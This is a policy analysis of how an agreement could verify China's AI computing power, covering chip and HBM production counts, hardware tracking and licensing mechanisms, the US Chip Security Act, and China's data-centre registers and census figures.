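SMIC makes most of China's AI processors. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated its capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's AI chips need only a small part of that. At 80 dies a wafer, 5% of the 2026 capacity would yield almost three million dies a year. If four in ten worked, that would be over a million usable dies.

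Inspectors would therefore have to know what the other 95% was being used to make. They could often tell from the size of the dies, which are about 400 square millimetres each in the Ascend 950 and 137 in a recent Huawei phone processor. But they would have to check often, because changing a few per cent of a factory's schedule could yield a million dies.

Huawei is also equipping its own factories. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and that it operates through a growing set of shell companies. A Chinese declaration that listed only SMIC's lines would probably leave out a good deal of chipmaking capacity.

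Fewer companies make HBM. CXMT makes memory in Hefei and Beijing and is building in Shanghai, and Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller company, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Part of the packaging industry is near the same sites. Two packaging and testing companies are next to CXMT's Hefei factory or a street away, and one of them earns over 99% of its revenue from CXMT, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. Hefei's government gathered suppliers there to help the industry, but having them close together would also make inspections easier.

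HBM is probably the best single component to count. Few companies can make it, phones do not use it, and it is the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip. It also has to pass through a specialised packaging plant. More than a thousand wires connect each stack to the processor, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains, and an ordinary circuit board cannot fit wires that densely. The plant instead mounts the stack beside the processor on an interposer, a base of silicon or similar material. A count of stacks leaving the memory plants can therefore be checked against a count of packages.

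But the number of memory plants is growing. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* lists new or planned factories for Swaysure in Shenzhen, JHICC in Jinjiang and YMTC in Wuhan. The factories would make ordinary memory at first, but inspectors would have to check that they had not switched to HBM.

### From stacks to chips

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. The smaller version of the 950DT uses four stacks of a newer type with more capacity, so two million of those would be enough for 500,000 chips.

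The difference is smaller in computing power. A 910C is worth about 0.8 H100e and a 950DT about 0.5, so two million stacks of the type each chip uses would support 200,000 H100e in 910Cs or 250,000 in 950DTs. Inspectors can therefore roughly estimate computing power by counting stacks, even when they do not know which chips the stacks will go into, as long as they record the capacity of each stack.

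They would also have to agree on what they were counting. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimated that China could make about seven million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips at eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield. That calculation works only if "dies" means finished stacks, because seven million single dies, stacked eight high, would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips. If it does mean stacks, the estimate is three and a half times SemiAnalysis' forecast for the same year.

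Forecasts of future output start from the number of wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM. Epoch AI takes its figures from SemiAnalysis:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month | All CXMT wafers a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI assumes that chips are finished about five months after the wafers, and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. It assumes the rest goes to other Chinese chip designers.

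Yield makes these forecasts very uncertain. Wang and colleagues model a 35% yield for the memory dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 25% overall. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) cites experts who expected CXMT's yield to stay below 40% until the second half of 2026. The same wafers produce 1.6 times as many stacks at 40% as at 25%. In 2028 that difference would add as many stacks as another 60,000 wafers a month.

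CXMT might also make less HBM than the table shows. Ordinary memory currently earns it more money and yields over three times as many bits per wafer as HBM. CXMT's share-sale prospectus includes no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still forecast rapid growth in its HBM output because they expect the government to push for it. They used the prospectus to help estimate how small CXMT's past HBM output was. Chinese chipmakers otherwise disclose little, and Zakaria lists basic questions about CXMT's factories that outsiders cannot answer.

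### Foreign parts already in China

A count that starts at Chinese factories would miss the parts that Huawei and others bought abroad. SemiAnalysis puts their imports at 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in the month between the US announcing its HBM controls and enforcing them. TSMC made about 2.9 million processor dies for Huawei, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected those dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

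The sellers presumably have records of what they supplied. It is harder to say how much is left. Epoch AI worked this out with what is in effect a material balance:

- It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 contained about 6.1 million stacks. Since a fifth of packages fail, Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them.
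- That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after further failures.

If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks, or if only a tenth of packages had failed, the remaining stacks would be enough for about 410,000 chips. Either change adds 130,000 chips, or about 0.1 million H100e, which is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects all Chinese-made HBM to support in 2026.

This problem should shrink as Huawei uses up its stockpile of imported memory stacks. The stacks will then be inside finished chips, and inspectors will have to find them in data centres. Most of the stacks also have too little capacity for the 950DT, so Huawei could use any leftovers only in older designs. If it were still making 910Cs in 2028, inspectors would have reason to ask where the memory came from.

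Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM through third countries. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes enough of this memory for 80,000 chips, a figure it calls highly speculative because it rests on unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors. An agreement could reduce this uncertainty by also counting memory at foreign factories. AI Frontiers estimates that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production. If all three reported every stack they sold, each one could be checked against declared packages.

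### The Ascend 950PR

Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to do without HBM. These are 950PRs, whose memory is probably similar to the ordinary kind in phones. A 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It also went into mass production early in 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory could also be a custom design between the two types.

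| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Source of memory | Computing power, H100e | Where inspectors could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 950PRs | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 0.38 million | Processor and packaging plants |
| 430,000 910Cs | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.34 million | Packaging plants, and SMIC where it made the dies |
| 240,000 950DTs | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 0.12 million | Processor, memory and packaging plants |
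| 80,000 950DTs | Smuggled HBM | 0.04 million | Processor and packaging plants |

If inspectors had counted only the HBM leaving Chinese plants this year, they would have accounted for about a seventh of Huawei's new computing power. Counting ordinary memory as well would not help much, because the 950PRs need about 96 million gigabytes of it, as much as 12 million phones with eight gigabytes each, and CXMT earns nearly all its revenue from ordinary memory.

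The chips that an HBM count misses are also less useful. SemiAnalysis considers slower memory unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, a stage of running a model that depends more on processing power than on memory speed. Counting HBM might therefore still limit the chips best suited to training, but it would give Huawei a reason to design more chips without HBM. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no sign of this, though Epoch AI notes that such plans can change when memory is scarce enough.

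A count of processors would close most of this gap, because the 950PR and the 950DT use the same dies. SMIC's output would show how many Ascend 950s Huawei could make, and the HBM count would show how many of them could have fast memory. Inspectors would still need to check the packaging plants to confirm both figures and to detect chips made from imported parts.

### What toolmakers can see

Foreign governments already learn something about these factories from the companies that equip them. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT relies on lithography machines from ASML and on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. These companies know what they have sold, and their engineers visit the plants to service it. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, publicly reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in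 the fourth quarter. Epoch AI treats this as a rough sign of Chinese plans to stack dies.

Sales records are a less exact guide to output. One analysis found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, so a machine may arrive years before it is used. Toolmakers also owe their customers confidentiality, and what their service engineers see does not necessarily reach governments.

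| What an outsider wants to know | While Chinese factories use foreign tools | Once Chinese tools replace them |
|---|---|---|
| How many machines a plant has | Toolmakers' sales, customs records | A Chinese declaration, or what Chinese toolmakers publish |
| How hard the machines run | Service visits, orders for spare parts | Counters or inspectors on site |
| Whether a new plant is coming | Orders for tools, often well in advance | Satellite images of construction, company filings |
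| Which chips it makes | Little without inspectors | Little without inspectors |

Chinese tools will replace foreign ones at different speeds. Zakaria found that two Chinese companies, AMEC and Naura, already sell machines for etching the vertical connections in HBM, although their performance in mass production is uncertain. China met about 15% of its own need for advanced etching tools and 5–10% for deposition tools, which add thin layers of material. Huawei has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which can sell to Huawei's factories without leaving a record abroad. China will rely on foreign machines longest for lithography. Zakaria thinks CXMT can make several more generations of memory on the older DUV machines it can already get.

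Export controls probably shorten the time that foreign companies will have this view of Chinese factories. The United States restricts some of the equipment for making vertical connections in HBM, and Chinese companies have built replacements. Most bonding machines are not restricted, and Chinese factories still buy them from European and Japanese firms. A ban on servicing, which the MATCH Act could include, would also remove foreign engineers from factories that are already running.

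*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification later. Under that policy, suppliers could sell tools to China on condition that inspectors have access to the plants that use them. Beijing has more reason to accept this for lithography machines, which it cannot yet replace, than for etching machines, which it increasingly can. Once Chinese factories no longer need foreign tools, Washington will need Beijing's consent to get production figures that it can now partly obtain from its allies' order books.

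## Chip tracking and built-in limits on hardware the West does not make

Counting chips at the factory shows how many a country has made, but not where they went or what their owners are computing. Engineers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or server that report or limit where and how people use it. Most published designs assume Nvidia chips and an American regulator who suspects a foreign buyer of cheating. Limits that bind both the United States and China would need the same functions in Huawei's Ascend chips, which American regulators cannot order Huawei to change.

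### How the mechanisms work

Most of these mechanisms depend on a secret number, called a private key, that the manufacturer writes into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. As long as nobody copies the private key, a valid signature must have come from that chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem in checking a chip's location.

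Location verification uses signed messages and a clock. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that

distance from the server ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be less than 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a research institute in Washington, found this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers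 would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A usage licence lets a chip work only while it has permission. The chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs that number together with an allowance, such as a quantity of operations. The chip checks the signature and counts the allowance down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply. One RAND design cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Each request contains a new random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. In the most detailed design Ansari reviews, 10,000 small blocks spread across the chip each check the licence separately. Each block has 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

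On-chip metering counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia included them to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A meter also doesn't record which model the operations went into. To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors would have to match the readings of thousands of chips to particular runs without counting any operation twice.

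Attestation lets a verifier check what software a chip ran. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip computes and signs a short fingerprint of the code loaded there, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint of an approved program. A developer could use this to show that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. According to Ansari, the protection does not yet extend across the thousands of linked chips in a leading training run.

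The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), combines these functions. A small "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and its outside connections. It monitors the instructions and data passing between them, keeps signed records and can enforce agreed rules, such as which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. If someone opens the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Without keys it cannot sign anything, so the next check would reveal the tampering.

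Ansari thinks such tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but would not have the resources to do so on thousands of them.

### What is ready

Ansari's review of April 2026 rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, from those that governments could use today to those that exist only as ideas. These are the ones that bear most directly on limits between two states:

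| Mechanism | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirm which chips are at a site | Deployable now |
| Location by timed signals | Show that a chip is within some distance of a server | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
| On-chip metering | Count operations | Needs research |
| Attestation of AI workloads | Show which code ran | Needs research |
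| Licences enforced in hardware | Stop or slow an unlicensed chip | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Record activity and enforce rules | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Start a run only when several governments have signed | Speculative |

Ansari concluded that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The main exception is physical inspection, which the review lists among the core tools for a treaty and rates as deployable now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, without a panel of engineers, and other researchers are more hopeful about particular designs. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Even if they are right, an agreement signed soon would have to start with physical inspection.

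### The American tracking law

The United States is close to making a simpler mechanism compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. On 3 December, Tim Scott cleared it and two other export-control bills for the annual defence bill. It had not become law by 5 December.

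*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and timed signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice so that nobody has time to move anything out of the building.

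Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who with two colleagues had compared five ways of locating exported chips. They tested whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals passed all four tests. Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software all fell short on security. The group then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

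Chipmakers have publicly resisted the bill. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster intends to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips.

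Nvidia has since acted before the law required it to. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from signal delays and data its server sends, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is under 2% of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year.

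### How much of China's compute tracking would reach

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Location checks would help with smuggling but do little about remote use, because a server that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its owner says it is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection, that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In ChinaTalk's breakdown for the end of 2025, smuggled chips were about a sixth of the total. The bill's requirement applies to chips when they are exported, so it would mostly affect future smuggling.

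Chinese-made chips were almost a third of the same total, and the bill would not cover them. It applies to products exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but an Ascend chip that goes from a Chinese packaging plant to a Chinese data centre is not under any licence that Washington could attach conditions to. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to Ascend would therefore leave the tracking system.

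Analysts disagree about whether tracking would cause such switching. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that location checks would let Washington approve more exports without losing track of the chips, so fewer countries would turn to Chinese ones. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology with controls built into it.

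The effect inside China is probably small, because Beijing has already steered its companies away from Nvidia. Buyers elsewhere who dislike tracking need an alternative, and Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. The risk that these buyers switch to Huawei will grow as its output does.

### Why an Ascend chip's signature proves less

If Beijing agreed to location checks on Ascend chips, the distance calculation from the timed signal would work as before, but an American verifier could rely less on the signature, because Huawei would write the private keys and keep the register of public ones. A valid reply would prove that something holding the key was within a certain distance, but not that Huawei had put that key in only one chip or had entered every chip in the register.

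Ansari considers a compromise during design or manufacture a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips, because it affects a whole production run at once. Under export controls, the manufacturer is usually on the regulator's side and the buyer is the suspect. Under reciprocal limits, each government would be checking chips from a company that the other government can give orders to. Chinese inspectors would have the same reason to doubt Nvidia's register. Having foreign inspectors at the factory when the keys are installed would partly address this, and would fit well with counting chips there.

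Location checks would also serve a different purpose under a treaty. Export controllers want to know whether a chip has entered China, which is irrelevant for Ascend chips already there. Treaty inspectors would need to know whether a declared chip is still in its declared building. Placing it within one kilometre would require timing a signal's round trip to about seven millionths of a second, so inspectors would need their own server on the site, and the chip would have to reply with almost no variation in delay. That is much harder than telling Malaysia from China, and cameras or seals might do the job more cheaply.

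### The H20 backdoor dispute

China's reaction to one-sided mechanisms became clear in the summer of 2025. In mid-July Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the chip and to hand over supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

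Foster had made such demands in May, when he told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips and that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia denied the Chinese allegation, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on 5 August that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to be diverted (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025). The report made American assurances harder to believe, even though a tracker in a shipment is not a backdoor in a chip.

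The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and Beijing had a commercial reason to discredit a competitor of Huawei's, so the dispute is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the H20. It is much better evidence of how Beijing would react to an American-designed mechanism in chips that Chinese companies run. A buyer cannot easily rule out that a channel for location reports could also carry other data or a shutdown command. If the Chip Security Act becomes law and the Commerce Department chooses timed signals, Nvidia will no longer be able to say that its chips have no tracking function.

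The United States objected in a similar way when China set the rules. In 2003 Beijing announced that wireless networking equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. The standard relied on a secret cipher available only to selected Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with them. After American officials protested, Beijing shelved the requirement in April 2004.

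Arms control engineers faced a simpler version of this problem in 1978. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets would have needed signed messages that the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, showed that a digital signature could carry hidden information. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000 (2^10 = 1,024). Signed reports from AI chips raise the same concern, so the country that hosts the chips will want to know exactly how they produce each signature.

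### Designs that neither side controls

An open design would let both governments examine the mechanism before anyone manufactured it. The FlexHEG proposal recommends building the guarantee processor from published designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip project that Google helped start. OpenTitan's processor core uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that Chinese chip designers use widely. The foundation that oversees RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions.

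A published design shows what a chip should contain, and inspectors would still need to check that the finished chips match it. They could pick some at random and take them apart. If a fraction *f* of the chips differ from the design, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips had been altered, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the batch held ten thousand chips or a million. The examiners would then have to recognise the alteration. That should be easier in a small guarantee processor than in an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, which is a good reason to keep the two separate.

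Open designs do not settle who grants permission for the chips to run. The FlexHEG proposal suggests licences that need approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. With only two governments, either rule requires both to approve, so each could halt the other's data centres by declining to sign. The proposal concedes that states would see fully automatic enforcement on the chip as a violation of sovereignty. A guarantee processor that only kept records would be easier to accept, and the two governments would decide how to respond to a breach.

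Alternatively, each country could build its own mechanism into its chips and let the other inspect it. START I handled missile tests this way. Each side designed its own instruments, but with few exceptions it could not encrypt the data they broadcast in flight, and it gave the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. For chips, Huawei and Nvidia would each build a meter and disclose how it worked. This would also suit China, which prefers its own cryptography and has a national signature standard, SM2, and its own counterpart to the security chips in Western computers. But each side would have to examine a complicated product that the other's engineers knew far better, and the companies would have to reveal a good deal about their best chips.

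Devices outside the chip avoid much of this. Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else. That connection is fast enough to run a finished text model but too slow to train a large model across many groups.

Suppose the 128 chips handle a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, so they need four megabytes a second. In training, each group would also have to share model updates with the others. For a model of a trillion parameters, at one byte each, one update is a terabyte, which would take nearly three days to send at four megabytes a second. Ordinary training shares updates every few seconds. Methods that share updates less often narrow this gap, and Ansari cites a small model that its developers synchronised only once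 every 38 minutes. The limit would therefore restrict the training of large models much more than that of small ones.

Inspectors could put such a device on the network cables of an Ascend cluster as easily as on an Nvidia one, without seeing any code. They could also read electricity meters, which give only a rough idea of activity. A uniform rule would still affect the two countries differently. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, so it would fit inside a 128-chip group. Huawei sells a system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs because each chip is weaker than Nvidia's, and the rule would split that system into three groups.

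| Option | Trust | Cost | Chips already in use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guarantee processor, jointly inspected | Both sides can review the design and sample the product | A new part and sealed housing for each chip; effect on speed unknown | Possible for one version | Needs research; strong physical security could take several years |
| Each side's own mechanism, open to checks | Each must examine the other's chips and registers of keys | Low for manufacturers, high for inspectors | Partly, through software updates | Location checks near-term; metering needs research |
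| Devices on network links and power | Simple equipment that both can take apart, but inspectors must enter the site | Equipment and staff at every site | Yes | Power readings deployable now; network limits near-term |

Devices outside the chip look like the best place to start because they work on hardware that is already installed and depend least on the honesty of Huawei or Nvidia. They cannot show which model a cluster is running, so they would be more useful for a limit on large training runs than for a rule about what models may do.

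### One supplier that takes direction from the state

Beijing could probably build tracking or limits into Chinese AI chips faster than Washington could into American ones, because a few firms design most of China's AI chips. Huawei releases new Ascend chips every year and sells mostly to companies that already follow official guidance on which chips to buy. The Chip Security Act has spent 19 months in Congress and would give the Commerce Department another year to act.

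China has imposed a similar requirement on electric vehicle makers, a much less concentrated industry. They must send position data and dozens of other readings from each car to government-backed monitoring centres. The Associated Press found in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were doing so, including Tesla and Volkswagen. A comparable rule for AI chips would give Beijing a register of the country's AI computing power, which its planners might want in any case.

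Those readings go to the Chinese government, however, and a foreign government would need them too. Beijing can order Huawei to install a meter, but it can also order Huawei to make an exception, so a Chinese mandate would speed up installation without making the readings more credible abroad. To make them credible, foreign inspectors would have to sample chips and watch the keys being installed. Beijing's authority over Huawei would at least let it admit those inspectors without negotiating with dozens of companies.

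## Declaring and watching data centres: China's computing network and outside observation

Before inspectors can read a meter in a data centre, they have to know the data centre exists. In China, they could learn this from satellite images or from the government, which has been compiling registers of the country's computing capacity for its own purposes. Comparing the two sources would reveal mistakes in both.

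### East Data, West Compute

In February 2022 Beijing launched East Data, West Compute, a programme to process data from the crowded eastern provinces in the west, where renewable energy is plentiful and the cooler climate makes machines easier to cool. Its eight regional hubs contain ten clusters of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) compares the programme with the earlier projects that moved water, electricity and gas across China. State telecom operators are probably the leading investors, though Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have also invested in particular hubs.

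Officials want the centres to work as one network, so that a company in Shanghai could run a job on idle machines in Gansu. The planning agency set out that goal in 2023, and the National Data Administration, which opened the same year, coordinates much of the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology writes technical rules, and its 2025 action plan on interconnection calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026 and a nationwide connection of "public" computing power by 2028.

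A construction plan for the network describes one national node and others for regions and industries. Suppliers register their capacity with a node, which gives that capacity an identifying code, reads operating data through a gateway and helps users find a supplier. By September 2026 officials had approved 17 regional nodes, according to a CCTV report, and had built more than 70 high-capacity links connecting the hubs and other important regions.

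The network is still patchy. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026), by the state research institute 中国信通院, describes separate networks that telecom operators, local governments and others have built by industry or by region. Many centres in western China have also struggled to find customers. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that three of the ten clusters had filled only 34–41% of their racks, and that many of the western centres mostly stored data.

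### What the state already collects

Chinese ministries gather their data through local governments, so a city's notices to its companies show what the ministries ask for. *上海市经济和信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), from Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会), told the owners of every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks to register it on the China Computing Power Platform. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 230 H100s with their servers. The MIRI draft treaty would require registration starting at 16 H100s.

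In April 2025 the Shanghai commission passed on a more demanding request from the planning agency, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration, which were carrying out a national census of computing power as of 31 March. Companies had to report their computing power, investment, number of chips, the share of those chips that were Chinese, and the proportion of racks in use. The census included centres under construction or planned. Companies could not normally change a figure after submitting it.

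The state is now trying to replace such surveys with automatic reporting. CCTV reported that in January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring of all 31 mainland provinces and of "key" computing companies by the end of the year. Cailian Press reported that the platform had linked ten provinces by its 2025 conference and all 31 by September 2026.

| System | Who reports | What the state learns |
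|---|---|---|
| Platform registration | Centres above 100 standard racks | Each centre's size and other indicators |
| Census of March 2025 | Telecom, data-centre and cloud companies | Chip numbers, Chinese share, computing power, racks in use |
| Automated monitoring | Provinces and "key" companies | Capacity data, updated automatically |
| Local scheduling platforms | Suppliers that choose to join | Type and scale of compute for hire |
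| Energy inspections | In Shanghai, centres with 800 standard racks or more | Electricity use and efficiency |

A province can be linked to the platform even if some of its companies don't report. Xinhua listed unclear baseline figures and slow monitoring among the problems the platform was meant to solve. In July 2026 Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, said 70% of the country's computing resources were in a live database that the National Data Administration uses, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Outsiders don't know which companies account for the other 30%.

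The energy inspections may be the most useful of these systems for an agreement, although officials designed them to save electricity. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) applies them to computing centres with at least 800 standard racks or two megawatts. Under the industry ministry's 2024 inspection manual, companies check themselves before officials review the results. The manual bases efficiency on measurements, dividing a site's total electricity use by the electricity that reaches its computers, so Chinese officials should already know how much power the computers use at many large sites.

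### How useful would a Chinese declaration be?

If the two governments agreed to exchange lists of their data centres, China could probably produce one first. Companies in Shanghai had five days to answer the 2025 census. The United States has no comparable register, and private companies own most American compute. Five of them held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which had to derive the figure from company accounts and analysts' estimates. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that would have required companies to report their largest clusters, so an American declaration would need a new law or the companies' consent.

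More public information is available about American data centres than Chinese ones. Listed companies report what they spend and local authorities publish building permits, so a Chinese analyst could check much of an American list of data centres from Beijing, while an American analyst would find a Chinese list harder to check. The Shanghai notice forbade companies to pass census data to any organisation or individual and said leaks would be severely punished.

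A government can give up that kind of secrecy when it wants a treaty. During the SALT II negotiations of the 1970s, the Soviet Union gave the United States a count of its own long-range weapons for the first time. Until then, the negotiators had relied on American figures for both sides.

But Beijing built its registers to sell idle capacity. The industry ministry's explanation of the interconnection plan says computing power should become as easy to use as water or electricity. Customers need to know how much capacity is for hire and at what speed, whereas a treaty inspector needs to know the model, number and location of every chip, including those not for hire. The plan leaves out compute that a company keeps for itself, and Shanghai's scheduling platform covers only suppliers that apply to join it. The census went to telecom, data-centre and cloud companies, so it presumably missed military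 computers.

This problem also arose under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks and artillery on land. The Soviet Union assigned three army divisions to coastal defence under its navy, then claimed that their equipment did not count. The dispute lasted until June 1991. A government that wanted to keep AI chips off its list could likewise move them to an operator that did not have to report.

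Some of the people who report computing capacity also have reasons to misstate it. Data centres that receive government support must use only Chinese chips, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), and some provinces pay up to half the electricity bill of large centres that use them. An owner with smuggled Nvidia servers therefore has a motive to leave them out. Local officials have a motive to overstate capacity, since Beijing rewards growth. Zhongwei in Ningxia aims to have 800 EFLOPS by 2027 (one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second), about as much as the whole country reported for AI in June 2025. Hanso thinks this goal is unfeasible.

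Local figures also come in different units. Hanso's table of progress gives Zhangjiakou's capacity at 32-bit precision, Ningxia's at 16-bit, and several others with no precision stated. Chips do more calculations per second at lower precision, so the column's total would be meaningless.

### Checking the figure for June 2025

The national figures for AI compute are clearer, because officials usually state the numerical precision. At the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, they announced that the country's AI compute had reached 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision by June. That equals about 788,000 H100s, at one PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) each.

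Adjusting ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 back to June gives a total of about 1.35 million H100e inside China. Nearly all of the 460,000 H100e that China bought legally from foreign firms had arrived by then, because Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April. ChinaTalk put smuggling at 140,000 H100e in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025, which gives about 300,000 by June if the flow was steady. Chinese designers had supplied 904,000 H100e by December, but perhaps 600,000 of that existed in June, because Huawei shipped most of its 2025 chips in the second half of the year.

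The official figure is less than three-fifths of that, or about three-quarters if smuggled chips are left out. Estimates based on China's share of the world total give a similar result. If the world's stock grew at the rate of recent chip sales, it was roughly 12.6 million H100e in mid-2025. China's share would be 1.3 million at the 10% estimated in Epoch AI's customs study, or 1.9 million at the 15% that Tao quotes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

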